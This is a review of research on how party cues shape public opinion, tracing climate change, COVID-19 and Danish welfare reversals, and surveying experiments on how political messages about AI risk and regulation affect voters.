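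In 2014, Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook used an experiment on an energy law to study when people stop judging a law by which party supports it. Support from some politicians in each party weakened this habit, but a consensus between the two parties did not. Under a consensus, loyal voters in both parties know that their own party is in favor, so they can follow it as before. If each party is split, they have no clear line to follow and more reason to consider the law itself.

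Asking people to form an accurate opinion also weakened partisan reasoning in this experiment, whereas encouraging people to think harder had no effect in Tappin and McKay's. The instructions differed, and one experiment on one law is not enough to show which result is more typical.

Whether people follow their party or weigh the evidence matters because cross-party endorsement can close the partisan gap in more than one way. In an example with invented numbers, half of each party supports an AI law at the start. An endorsement from their own party raises support by 6 points, and one from the other party lowers it by 4.

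| Who endorses the law | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Democrats only | 56% | 46% | 10 |
| Both parties, if voters add the two cues together | 52% | 52% | 0 |
| Both parties, if the out-party cue no longer repels | 56% | 56% | 0 |

Cross-party endorsement removes the gap in both of the last two rows, but support is 4 points higher in the bottom one. Neither result requires voters to think more carefully about the law. If Republican politicians withdrew their support, Republican voters would lose the cue that had kept them in favor, and the 10-point gap would open. Voters persuaded by the evidence would be less likely to change their minds.

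*Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022) compared the effects of endorsements from one party, a bipartisan coalition and nonpartisan experts. The 12,955 respondents lived in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, Britain and the United States. In every country, liberals and conservatives supported a policy more when their own side's politicians proposed it than when the other side's did. Policies from bipartisan coalitions and from experts had broader support. A follow-up experiment in the United States on sharing vaccines between countries gave similar results. Flores and colleagues also found that Americans were not exceptionally polarized, which suggests that British voters could divide over AI too if their parties did.

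Respondents in this study tended to dislike and distrust politicians from the other side, but they liked and trusted experts about as much as their own politicians. A coalition of politicians from both parties therefore includes someone each voter is likely to distrust, while voters on both sides tend to trust an expert. Experts may have less of an advantage on AI, because voters have reasons unrelated to party to doubt them. Prominent AI researchers disagree openly about the risk of extinction, and some of the best-known people who warn of it run companies that sell AI.

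The pandemic is a useful comparison because the policies concerned a deadly and unfamiliar threat. But respondents could see the disease spreading around them, and the researchers asked which measures they supported rather than whether they thought the virus was dangerous.

### When the parties are far apart

Disagreement between politicians may also change how voters weigh arguments. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) tested this with two issues, oil drilling and a bill to give legal status to some young immigrants. They varied the strength of the arguments on each side and told some people which side each party took. They also described the parties either as far apart and internally united, or as closer together with members on both sides.

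People tended to favor the side with the stronger argument, even if their own party was on the other side, unless the parties were polarized. In that case, they tended to follow their party even if its argument was weaker. They also became more confident in their opinions, although those opinions rested less on the substance of the issue.

People knew their party's position in both cases, so the difference was in how much weight they gave it. This suggests that cross-party endorsement protects people's openness to persuasion as well as the average level of concern. A good argument about the danger of AI may persuade people in either party as long as Republicans and Democrats can be found on both sides of the debate, but once the parties have taken opposite sides, it may persuade mostly people whose party already makes it.

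### Arguments that still work against a leader's cue

*Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand, 2023) reports a much larger experiment that casts doubt on the last step of that reasoning. It tested 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues with 4,531 Americans. Some read a message with arguments and evidence for one side of an issue, and some learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the other side. Others saw both or neither.

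The leaders' positions influenced people, often more than the arguments did. But the arguments changed opinions about equally whether or not people knew their leader disagreed. People seemed to treat the argument and the leader's position as separate pieces of information and to take account of both.

Suppose an argument for regulating AI raises Republicans' support for regulation by 5 points, and news that Trump opposes regulation lowers their support by 10. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern Tappin and colleagues found.

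| Republican support for AI regulation | No word from Trump | Trump opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| No argument | 50% | 40% |
| Argument in favor | 55% | 45% |

The argument raises support by 5 points in both columns, so the fall from 50% to 45% does not mean that Republicans ignored the argument out of loyalty. If they had, the figure in the bottom right would be 40%.

Strong party cues and effective arguments can exist together because the two effects are separate. Barber and Pope measured how far a leader's cue moves opinion, and that effect can be large. Tappin and colleagues measured whether arguments persuade people less when a party leader objects. Most experiments that find powerful cues don't test whether those cues weaken arguments.

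The findings of Cohen and of Druckman and colleagues are harder to reconcile with this result, because in both studies party cues seemed to cancel the effect of content. Cohen's groups of students were too small to rule out a content effect of a few tenths of a point on the seven-point scale. Druckman and colleagues set strong and weak arguments against each other, while Tappin and colleagues compared a message with no message. An argument may well move people when it is the only one they read, but lose its effect when they also read an opposing argument. Druckman and colleagues also stressed to respondents that whole parties were far apart, which may be a stronger cue than one leader's disagreement.

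Tappin and colleagues tested far more issues and messages, so their result deserves more weight on whether party loyalty generally makes people unreceptive to arguments. It is encouraging for anyone who wants to persuade voters about AI after a party leader has dismissed the danger. But support may not rise overall, because the leader's cue may have a larger effect than the persuasive message.

### From one message to years of argument

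Everyone in a survey experiment sees the message, but most people miss most political speeches. A cue that lowers support by 10 points among those who notice it therefore lowers national support by only 2 points if a fifth of voters notice it. Politicians also repeat themselves, which increases the effect. Suppose one warning raises concern by 4 points and the effect halves each week. If a politician gives the warning weekly, the effect just after each speech is 4 points, then 6, then 7, and it approaches 8. Four weeks after the last speech, only half a point is left. A survey that questions people minutes after one message measures only the first 4 points, not the build-up or the decay.

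Repetition may also teach voters which party an issue is associated with, an effect this arithmetic leaves out. After years of speeches, people know their party's position without being told. A cue in an experiment will then have little effect, because people in the comparison group already know what it says. Experiments on long-divided issues may therefore understate what cues have done over time. Many people do not yet know the parties' positions on AI, so experiments run now should detect larger effects.

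People also choose their media, so some hear mostly one party's messages. This choice is one of the main reasons the parties' supporters have different information, and experiments that assign messages at random remove it.

In 2016 voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax that would have paid for cuts in other taxes. The proposal had supporters and opponents in both parties, so a cue from either party was believable. Phillip Ehret, Leaf Van Boven and David Sherman tested such cues on 504 of the state's voters. People viewed the measure more favorably when politicians from their own party supported it than when politicians from the other party did, and a replication with 1,178 people gave similar results. Cues evidently still matter when a policy is real and on the ballot, though each person again saw them only once.

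For *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, Broockman and Butler persuaded sitting state legislators to send official letters to their constituents. The researchers randomly chose which letters stated the legislator's position and how fully they justified it. In a later telephone survey that seemed unconnected to the letters, voters often adopted the legislator's position, even when the letter had given little reason for it. The result is unlikely to be a product of the survey setting, because voters could have thrown the letters away and no interviewer was waiting for their reaction. But state legislators are less famous than presidents, and most constituents rarely hear an opponent attack their legislator's views on a particular bill.

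Researchers cannot randomly assign the real decisions of national parties. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa studied two welfare reforms in Finland in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State* and found that voters' preferences shifted in response to measures their own parties had introduced. Parties can evidently move supporters toward their position even on benefit cuts, which are normally unpopular. Other events during the same period could explain part of the shift.

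These experiments can measure how people respond when told that both parties support a policy, but they cannot show how long politicians will keep agreeing. In an election year, a party leader who sees an advantage in breaking with the other side can do so.

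## What happened to opinion on climate change and COVID-19

Politicians in several countries have agreed about a danger or a policy and later disagreed, so researchers can compare their voters before and after the split. The longest record is on climate change in the United States.

### How American voters divided over climate change

For about twenty years, American politicians of both parties voted for environmental protection. The Senate passed the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 unanimously, and Richard Nixon signed them. In 1990, the House passed further amendments by 401 votes to 25. *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber, 2013) notes that supporters included Mitch McConnell, later the Republican leader in the Senate, and Jim Inhofe, later the Senate's most vocal climate skeptic. The public was not much divided by party either. Guber cites a 1980 review of the research, which concluded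 that party was "not a crucial variable" in explaining environmental concern.

The agreement in Congress was weaker than the votes suggest. House Democrats already supported environmental laws more than House Republicans did in the 1970s, and two sociologists predicted in 1974 that business would resist once the costs became clear. Researchers at the time thought public enthusiasm was keeping politicians in agreement. If so, the small partisan gap among voters partly caused the agreement in Congress.

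Between 1990 and 1997, conservatives fought what became the Kyoto Protocol, an international treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions. They attacked its cost and the science behind it. Voters had still not divided by party in 1997, when 46% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said the effects of global warming had already begun (Dunlap 2008, *Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows*).

In the fall of 1997, President Bill Clinton's administration campaigned for the Kyoto climate treaty while prominent Republicans voiced doubts. *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming* (Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, 2000) compared surveys taken just before and just after the debate. The researchers' own summary in *Resources*, *American Opinion on Global Warming*, gives the results for people who called themselves strong Democrats or strong Republicans.

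| View | Strong Democrats, before and after | Strong Republicans, before and after | Partisan gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world has been warming | 72% → 86% | 68% → 69% | 4 → 17 |
| The world will warm in future | 75% → 76% | 67% → 55% | 8 → 21 |
| Government should limit air pollution by business | 88% → 93% | 84% → 80% | 4 → 13 |
| Countries receiving US aid should have to cut pollution | 74% → 84% | 67% → 70% | 7 → 14 |

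The gap widened on all four questions, but Republicans hardly moved on past warming, became more doubtful about future warming and moved slightly towards the administration on foreign aid. Even the 12-point fall is weak evidence of backlash, because Republicans were hearing skepticism from their own side in the same weeks. The surveys were also small, with 688 and 725 respondents. If about 100 in each were strong Republicans, the margin of error on that fall would be roughly 13 points. National opinion barely changed, with belief in past warming rising from 77% to 79%.

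Most of the division came from people who said they knew little about global warming. Among them, the gap on past warming grew from 1 point to 20, compared with 9 to 11 among people who said they knew more. Zaller's model predicts larger movements among the attentive. Guber later found that pattern in Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010, where people divided by party only as they came to understand the issue and learned where politicians stood. Perhaps a short, heavily publicized campaign moves people who have few views of their own, while years of argument divide those who follow it.

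*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) reports that in the 1990s, before news coverage presented climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. Later, following the news became perhaps the strongest predictor of skepticism among conservatives. Conservative values alone cannot easily explain this reversal, since attentive conservatives had held those values all along.

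Since 2001, the polling company Gallup has asked whether rising temperatures are due more to human activities or to natural changes. The table combines figures from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*, from Dunlap and from The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018).

| Year | Democrats who blame human activities | Republicans who do | Partisan gap |
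|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| 2008 | 73% | 42% | 31 |
| 2018 | 89% | 35% | 54 |
| 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 |

Republicans account for nearly all of the change on this question up to 2008, but Democrats account for most of the change on whether the effects have begun. Between 1997 and 2008, agreement that they had begun rose by 30 points among Democrats and fell by 6 among Republicans. After 2008, Republicans moved more, falling another 13 points to 28% in 2026, while Democrats rose to 82%. Krosnick, Malka and Yeager, in *Getting Warmer*, likewise found that the gap had grown mainly because Democrats and people without a party moved towards the scientific consensus. Much of the early sorting therefore looks like voters following their own side, which can be explained without a backlash.

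The order of events fits the idea that voters are slower to divide along party lines while politicians agree. National politicians split on climate change during the 1990s, and a large gap among voters appeared over the following decade. But the parties were also moving apart on many other issues in those years, and climate change might have divided voters anyway. Guber compared the environment with nearly a dozen other national issues and found that by 2010 Democrats and Republicans were further apart on it than on any of the others, which suggests that general polarization is only part of the explanation.

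### Whether Democrats' warnings drove Republicans away

In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue that Republicans became skeptical of climate change largely in reaction to Democrats. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into measures of climate skepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986 to 2014. They also used computer analysis to count how often news coverage contained cues from each party and other possible influences.

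Merkley and Stecula used these series to test whether Democratic cues came before Republican skepticism or after it. This kind of test shows whether the number of Democratic cues in one quarter helps predict skepticism in the next, after allowing for how skeptical people already were. If skepticism tends to rise after a burst of Democratic statements, but Democrats don't tend to speak more after a rise in skepticism, then the statements are the more likely cause. They found that Democratic cues came before increases in Republican skepticism, and that cues from Democrats mattered more than cues from Republicans. To get better evidence of cause, they also ran an experiment with party cues on 3,000 Americans. From the two studies together, they conclude that out-party cues produced a backlash.

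This is the most direct historical evidence that warnings can backfire, and it applies uncomfortably well to AI. But a timing test cannot rule out a third factor. Democrats talk about climate change most when a bill or treaty is near, which is also when its opponents spend the most to fight it. The experiment avoids this problem, but its participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. By then, most Americans had also spent years hearing which party worried about the climate.

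Counting cues also doesn't measure how persuasive each one is. *Who's to Blame for Climate Denialism?*, a Breakthrough Institute debate over Merkley and Stecula's argument, includes the reply that a confident performer with a good story will beat a nervous scientist who speaks in caveats. If so, a few skeptics could have influenced opinion more than their share of news coverage implies.

*The great divide* (Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster, 2017) compared quarterly changes in concern from 2001 to 2014 with news coverage, extreme weather, major scientific reports, the economy and foreign conflict. Some of its results suggest that partisan outlets strengthened the views of people who already agreed with them, and that Republicans discounted the problem when liberal outlets stressed it. The second pattern resembles the backlash Merkley and Stecula describe, although here the messenger was a news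 organization.

Other polls show that Republicans accepted part of the message while resisting the people who delivered it. Dunlap reports that between 1997 and 2008, the share of Republicans who thought most scientists believed global warming was occurring rose from 39% to 56%, and the share who expected it to threaten them seriously in their lifetimes rose from 21% to 29%. Over the same years, the share who said the news exaggerated the problem rose from 34% to 59%. The information effect may have outweighed the out-party cue effect on some questions but not on others. The gain in perceived threat did not last, and by 2026 only 12% of Republicans expected a serious threat in their lifetimes.

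Silence from Democrats did not help much either. Guber, Bohr and Dunlap (2020), in *'Time to Wake Up'*, analyzed 2,727 speeches given in Congress between 1996 and 2015. Democrats said relatively little about climate change in the years after a major bill failed in the Senate, and newspaper coverage and public concern fell too. A recession was also under way, so the evidence for a link is weak, but it suggests that when politicians stop warning to avoid a backlash, their own voters may become less concerned.

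### Organized doubt and the cost of acting

Conservative foundations, think tanks and energy companies cast doubt on climate science for years before voters divided over it. *Climate Change Denial and Skepticism*, a review of the research, traces these efforts to the mid-twentieth century. In 2002, political consultants were coaching Republican candidates on how to oppose climate policy without offending voters. The campaigns began early enough to be a cause of the division, and Merkley and Stecula's results do not rule them out. Much of the campaigns' material reached the public through Republican politicians, so the effects of the campaigns and the politicians are nearly impossible to separate.

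Two comparisons suggest that doubts about climate science don't explain the whole partisan division. Guber found that Democrats and Republicans had also moved apart on air pollution and the loss of rainforests. Tesler compared climate change with evolution, another subject on which many conservatives reject a scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news were no more likely than other conservatives to doubt evolution, so political messages seem to have created doubts about climate change but not about evolution.

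Some Republicans may have doubted climate change because they disliked the remedy. Inhofe once told the Senate that support for action had been widespread "until we realized what the cost would be". In the speeches that Guber and colleagues studied, Republicans talked much more than Democrats about energy production and about cap-and-trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to emit. Conservatives had once liked cap-and-trade because it used markets, but Republicans later attacked it as "cap-and-tax". Many Democrats avoided defending it during the 2008 Senate debate, when gasoline cost nearly $4 a gallon.

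*Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech* (Coan, Malla and colleagues, 2026) extended the record from 1994 to 2023. Republicans were about 12 times as likely as Democrats to make contrarian claims, and a growing proportion of speeches criticized the cost of climate solutions. Members from districts with more fossil fuel jobs were more likely to make contrarian claims, which suggests that local interests mattered as well as dislike of Democrats. Still, politicians may emphasize cost because they already oppose a policy and because cost is easier to attack than temperature records.

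The size of the political divide also depends on the kind of question asked. Guber describes research from 1998 in which liberals and conservatives reported very similar levels of worry about environmental problems but differed more over spending and regulation. The dispute over remedies may later have changed how people saw the danger.

### Republicans who called for climate action

Several prominent Republicans warned about climate change. Senator John McCain proposed limits on emissions with the Democrat Joe Lieberman in 2003 and supported cap-and-trade when he ran for president in 2008. That year Newt Gingrich, a former Republican speaker of the House, appeared with the Democratic speaker, Nancy Pelosi, in a television advertisement calling for action. Dunlap wondered at the time whether McCain's position would influence ordinary Republicans.

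McCain's and Gingrich's support for action on climate change did not stop Republicans from becoming more skeptical. Guber reports that the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of warming fell from 77% to 59% in the few years up to 2010, with most of the decline among Republicans. But the two men are a poor test of partisan cues, because neither kept up his support. McCain opposed the main Democratic cap-and-trade bill in 2009, and Gingrich called his climate advertisement a foolish mistake when he ran for president in 2011. Mitt Romney, the party's next nominee, was warned that accepting basic climate science was "political suicide".

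The Republicans who kept warning about climate change were less famous. Two House members from Maryland, Wayne Gilchrest and Roscoe Bartlett, gave speeches about melting ice and rising seas, perhaps because their state's coast was at risk. A voter in Texas would probably never have heard of them. After the 1990s, American voters never saw a sustained warning from Republican leaders that their party did not contradict, though they might have responded to that most.

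Experiments suggest that Americans would be less skeptical of human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it (Tesler). Researchers writing in The Monkey Cage reached a similar conclusion in 2018. By then, the share of Republicans who saw a scientific consensus had fallen from 53% to 42%, and the researchers thought Scott Pruitt's skepticism as head of the Environmental Protection Agency had probably contributed.

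A lone messenger may have little effect once a party's position is well known. By 2014, Republican leaders had been giving cues on climate change for two decades. In March of that year, Zhou (2016) showed 478 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents paragraphs linking climate change to free markets, national security, poverty or disaster preparation, each attributed to a fictional Democrat or a fictional former Republican congressman. The participants tended to reject messages that went against their party's position.

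### Danish parties that changed their minds

American politicians diverged gradually, while the science, the economy and the parties themselves were also changing, so Denmark gave researchers a much cleaner test of party cues. In 2010 and 2011 the Liberal Party, which led a center-right government, abruptly reversed its position on two welfare schemes it had defended. It agreed to shorten the period for which people could draw unemployment benefits, and then proposed to abolish the early retirement pension.

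*How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (Slothuus and Bisgaard, 2021) used surveys that interviewed the same people five times around these events. The party's supporters changed their opinions immediately and substantially, even when the new position contradicted their earlier beliefs. Tracking individuals ruled out the possibility that the party had simply gained supporters who liked the cuts. An earlier analysis of the two reversals, *Political Parties as Opinion Leaders* (Slothuus and Petersen), found that opinion divided along party lines and that the shifts were as large as those in experiments.

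Public opinion divided clearly by party. The government's reasons for the cuts may have convinced some voters, but if those reasons alone had changed opinion, supporters of other parties should have moved in the same direction. The financial crisis is a poor explanation for the same reason.

In *When Can Political Parties Lead Public Opinion?*, Slothuus studied a Danish party's sudden change in how it presented an issue and found that even strong supporters accepted the new framing only to a limited extent. The reversals also concerned policies rather than beliefs about facts, but Slothuus and Bisgaard report in a separate article that parties can also influence how supporters interpret facts.

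The Danish case suggests that voters can quickly divide along party lines once a whole party changes sides on an issue they already follow. This happened more slowly in the United States, probably because Republicans changed position one by one and many voters weren't paying attention. If cross-party endorsement limits division only while it lasts, it may give very little protection once a party leader abandons it.

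### Britain's climate consensus

British politicians kept climate change out of party conflict for longer. In 2008, under a Labour government, Parliament passed the Climate Change Act, which set legal limits on emissions. Only a handful of members voted against it, and the Conservatives under David Cameron had campaigned for such a law. In 2019 a Conservative government tightened the target to net zero emissions by 2050, and the House of Commons approved the change without a formal vote.

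Guber describes British climate policy as largely cross-party between 2006 and 2010, with disagreement growing afterwards. Observers blamed government spending cuts, the rise of the UK Independence Party and the country's approaching exit from the European Union. The party leaders' agreement still survived for more than a decade. In September 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, delayed several measures, including the ban on new petrol and diesel cars, arguing that they would cost families too much. In October 2025 his successor as party leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, ending a formal agreement between the two largest parties that had lasted about seventeen years.

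Agreement between Britain's parties never made their voters equally worried about climate change. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, people on the left in Britain were significantly more likely than those on the right to call it a major threat, as they were in the United States, Australia, Canada and Germany. A shared law does not remove differences in values, but agreement may have stopped politics from enlarging them. Tesler found that the United States was the only country in his comparison where interest in politics was linked to both more skepticism among conservatives and more conviction among liberals.

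The British case also complicates the idea that leaders end a consensus and supporters follow. By the time Badenoch made her promise, many former Conservative voters had moved to Reform UK, a party to the Conservatives' right that already opposed net zero. Most cared more about immigration than emissions. Badenoch may have been trying to win them back rather than leading them. Their departure also makes the remaining Conservative supporters look greener on average. Britain's consensus ended when energy was expensive and a new party could win votes by opposing it. Both may have mattered more than what scientists or ministers said about the danger.

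### The first months of the pandemic

COVID-19 confronted parties in many countries with the same new threat at the same time. In the United States, the parties sent different messages almost from the start. For *Elusive Consensus*, Jon Green and colleagues examined Twitter posts by members of Congress in early 2020. Democrats discussed the virus more often and stressed the threat to public health and workers, while Republicans put more emphasis on China and businesses. The researchers measured the difference by testing how well a computer could predict a politician's party from the words of a post. The predictions were most accurate in mid-February, before most Americans had changed how they lived. The public's early reactions also divided along party lines.

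Canadian politicians behaved differently. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* (2020), by Eric Merkley and colleagues, examined social media, internet searches and surveys. It found no member of Parliament from any party playing down the pandemic in its early weeks, and people's party affiliation made little difference to how seriously they took it. This fits the survey experiments by Flores and colleagues, in which measures proposed by politicians from both sides had broader support.

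The two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive. Canada's political system was already less polarized, and no Canadian leader was as dominant a source of cues as Donald Trump, who repeatedly said the virus would disappear. The Canadian study also covered only the opening phase of the pandemic. Agreement about the danger did not prevent later disputes over how much the government could require of people. The Liberals and Conservatives fought over vaccine mandates in the 2021 election campaign, and early in 2022 some Conservatives backed truck drivers who blockaded the center of Ottawa in protest.

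In March 2020 the US Senate voted 96 to 0 for a COVID-19 relief bill worth about $2 trillion, but voters still divided over how dangerous the virus was. Joint votes in Congress are a weaker cross-party endorsement than a shared public message, because a Republican voter could hear that senators had approved aid and also hear the president say that the danger was passing.

The partisan division over COVID-19 may have outlasted the emergency. In a survey of 5,111 American adults reported by The Spokesman-Review, about 90% of Democrats but only 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. The gap is far wider than before the pandemic because Republicans lost confidence while Democrats changed little. Scientists who warn about AI now address a public whose trust in them is more divided by party than it was when climate change first became a political issue.

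### What AI shares with each case

AI today looks most like climate change before the autumn of 1997. It is technical, few voters treat it as a priority, and the parties' supporters express similar general unease. Most people also still have only a vague idea of what they would have to give up to prevent an AI catastrophe. Climate change became harder to agree on when the remedy came to mean higher energy bills and lost jobs, and the same could happen with AI if limits on development appear to slow economic growth or sacrifice an advantage over China. Leading AI companies have themselves warned of catastrophe, whereas much of the fossil fuel industry promoted doubt, but AI companies may change their message when a specific law threatens their business.

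AI, like COVID-19, could cause a sudden emergency. A serious incident could force politicians to speak within days, and the American experience with COVID-19 suggests that their first messages would matter a great deal. But people eventually got direct evidence about the virus when they or their relatives fell ill. People told that AI may escape human control have no comparable evidence until it is too late.

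Like Barber and Pope's experiment on Trump, the Danish reversals suggest that a leader who changed position on AI could persuade many supporters to do the same. But the Danes were already familiar with the welfare schemes, and their party's change of position dominated the news. A reversal on AI might get much less attention.

Britain is the most encouraging precedent, since its main parties agreed on climate policy through several changes of government. The Climate Change Act gave that agreement legal force by setting targets that later governments had to meet or openly abandon. Most warnings about AI catastrophe are not backed by such a law, so politicians can stop giving them without having to repeal anything.

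## Experiments with political messages about AI

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied the party of a politician who warns of AI catastrophe. The closest tests each leave out the politician, the party or the catastrophe.

In a similar experiment, *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) randomly varied both the content and the source of messages about AI in a representative US survey. The messages dealt with racial bias in decision-making, automation at work and the social effects of large language models, so even a strong effect of the source would not show how people respond to warnings of catastrophe. The abstract describes the design but gives no results.

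### Warnings with no politician attached

The best estimate of the effect of the information in a warning comes from experiments with news headlines. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three of these with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

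In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5. In the third, the increase was 0.25 on the same scale and 0.31 on a scale from 1 to 10. The last increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests. On a 100-point scale, the three increases would be about 7, 6 and 3 points. Participants had just read five alarming headlines, so the views of a voter who listens inattentively to one speech would probably change less.

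Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that catastrophe warnings distract people from the harm AI already does, as critics often argue. In their second experiment, people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but in the larger third experiment they rated it 0.11 points higher, and neither difference was statistically significant. A politician who warns of extinction is therefore unlikely to make voters care less about misinformation or jobs, but is warning of a danger they find less plausible. Participants rated catastrophe as less likely than present harms or benefits, whichever headlines they had read.

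The content of a warning seems to matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), people answered questions before and after reading passages about language models or recommendation systems. Describing the systems as if they were people had at most a modest effect, while a text that warned of AI's dangers had a substantial one. Readers of the warning also began to use more humanlike language about AI.

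Much larger changes followed an event at Harvard University in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. Afterwards, the median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, while 20% of self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them.

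The pattern fits the idea that a message most influences people with few considerations of their own. But there was no comparison group, and people who spend an evening hearing about extinction are not typical voters. Soares also co-wrote the book. An hour or more of discussion may well persuade newcomers in a way headlines cannot, but few voters will ever spend that long on the subject.

### Statements by politicians with no party

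The largest experiment with political statements about AI was about jobs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). A control group read no statement, and the others read one of three versions of a three-paragraph statement by a fictitious politician whose party was not given. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced version combined the two.

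| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention, and the effects did not differ significantly by political ideology or country. Of the results so far, this one best supports the expectation that warnings broaden concern. It also fits the receive-accept-sample model, since there was no party label to give people on the left or right a reason to resist the message. They might have responded differently if the politician had been identified as a Democrat or Republican.

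The statements also brought people with opposite starting views closer together. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs, while the other two raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. This is partly because someone who already wants politicians to act cannot move any further on a yes-or-no question, so the people who change their answers will mostly be those who started on the other side. But Battiston and colleagues found that some groups, including people over 65 and people with negative feelings about technology, became more polarized in their choice of petition after reading a statement.

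Demand for action did not make people more willing to act themselves. The pessimistic statement left willingness to sign a petition unchanged, and the other two lowered it by 3 points or slightly more. Only about 3% of the whole sample went on to sign one on Change.org. A politician's warning could similarly persuade voters that the government should do something about AI without making them more likely to press for it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) goes further and argues that talking to the public directly about extinction will not build the civil society movement that its authors want. However, Battiston's petitions were about jobs, so they don't show whether warnings about extinction mobilize people more or less than warnings about unemployment.

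About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in policy preferences between the groups. The effects may have faded, but the follow-up was too small to rule out a modest lasting effect. If each of the four groups had about 750 people left, the margin of error on a difference between two of them would be roughly 5 points, so the researchers would probably have missed an effect half the size of the original 6.7-point increase.

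In a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws, American voters were asked whether they agreed with quotations from five public figures. Toscano and Stone (2026), who report the results in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, removed the speakers' names to avoid biasing the answers, so the results reflect responses to the words, not to the speakers. The share who agreed was 60% for a statement by Pope Leo XIV, 44% for one by Senator Josh Hawley, and 32% for one by the technology investor Marc Andreessen.

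The quotations were also very different. The pope called on people who build AI to cultivate moral discernment, a message that is hard to object to, while Hawley said AI was working against "the working man, his liberty and his worth". Neither quotation mentioned mass death or loss of control. If Toscano and Stone had shown all respondents the same quotation and put Hawley's name beside it for a random half, they could have measured how attributing a criticism of AI to a Republican senator changes people's responses to it.

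### What happens when a party is named

The experiment closest to testing partisan warnings about AI varied which party was said to misuse AI, rather than which party gave the warning. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024) recruited 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents in June 2024. Some read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, some read about those by Republican candidates, and the rest read nothing. All were then asked whether powerful AI systems "should be stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being".

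In the groups that read nothing, 28% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans supported this ban. Support rose significantly among Democrats who read about deception, whichever party the text blamed. This suggests that they did not judge the information by whether it helped their side, because the text blaming their own party should then have had much less effect. Democrats and Republicans who read about their own party's deception also saw a greater violation of norms, but they did not like the party any less.

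These results suggest that voters can take in unwelcome news about AI even when it names a party. But the text accused the party of using AI, and voters may react differently to a party that asks them to believe its claims about AI. Fake videos are also much easier to picture than a loss of human control. In a separate experiment with 1,985 people, Jungherr and colleagues found that 38% of those who read about deceptive campaign uses supported the ban, compared with 29% of those who read nothing. People can evidently want to stop AI development for reasons other than fear of catastrophe.

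*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tests more directly how an opposing party's label affects persuasion. In the experiment, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic belief with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them into the view held by most economists. One belief was that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the other party. In the strongest version, they also saw a picture of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

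Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among participants who read nothing beforehand, and by 0.86 points among those who read the strongest message. In the terms used for warnings about AI, the information effect was 1.20 and the out-party cue effect was −0.34. The message reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%, but people still moved towards the chatbot's view, so there was no net backlash. This reduction did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, or between strong partisans and others. Participants who had read the strongest message wrote and argued more, which fits the loyalty explanation of cues better than the idea that people stop listening to a source they distrust.

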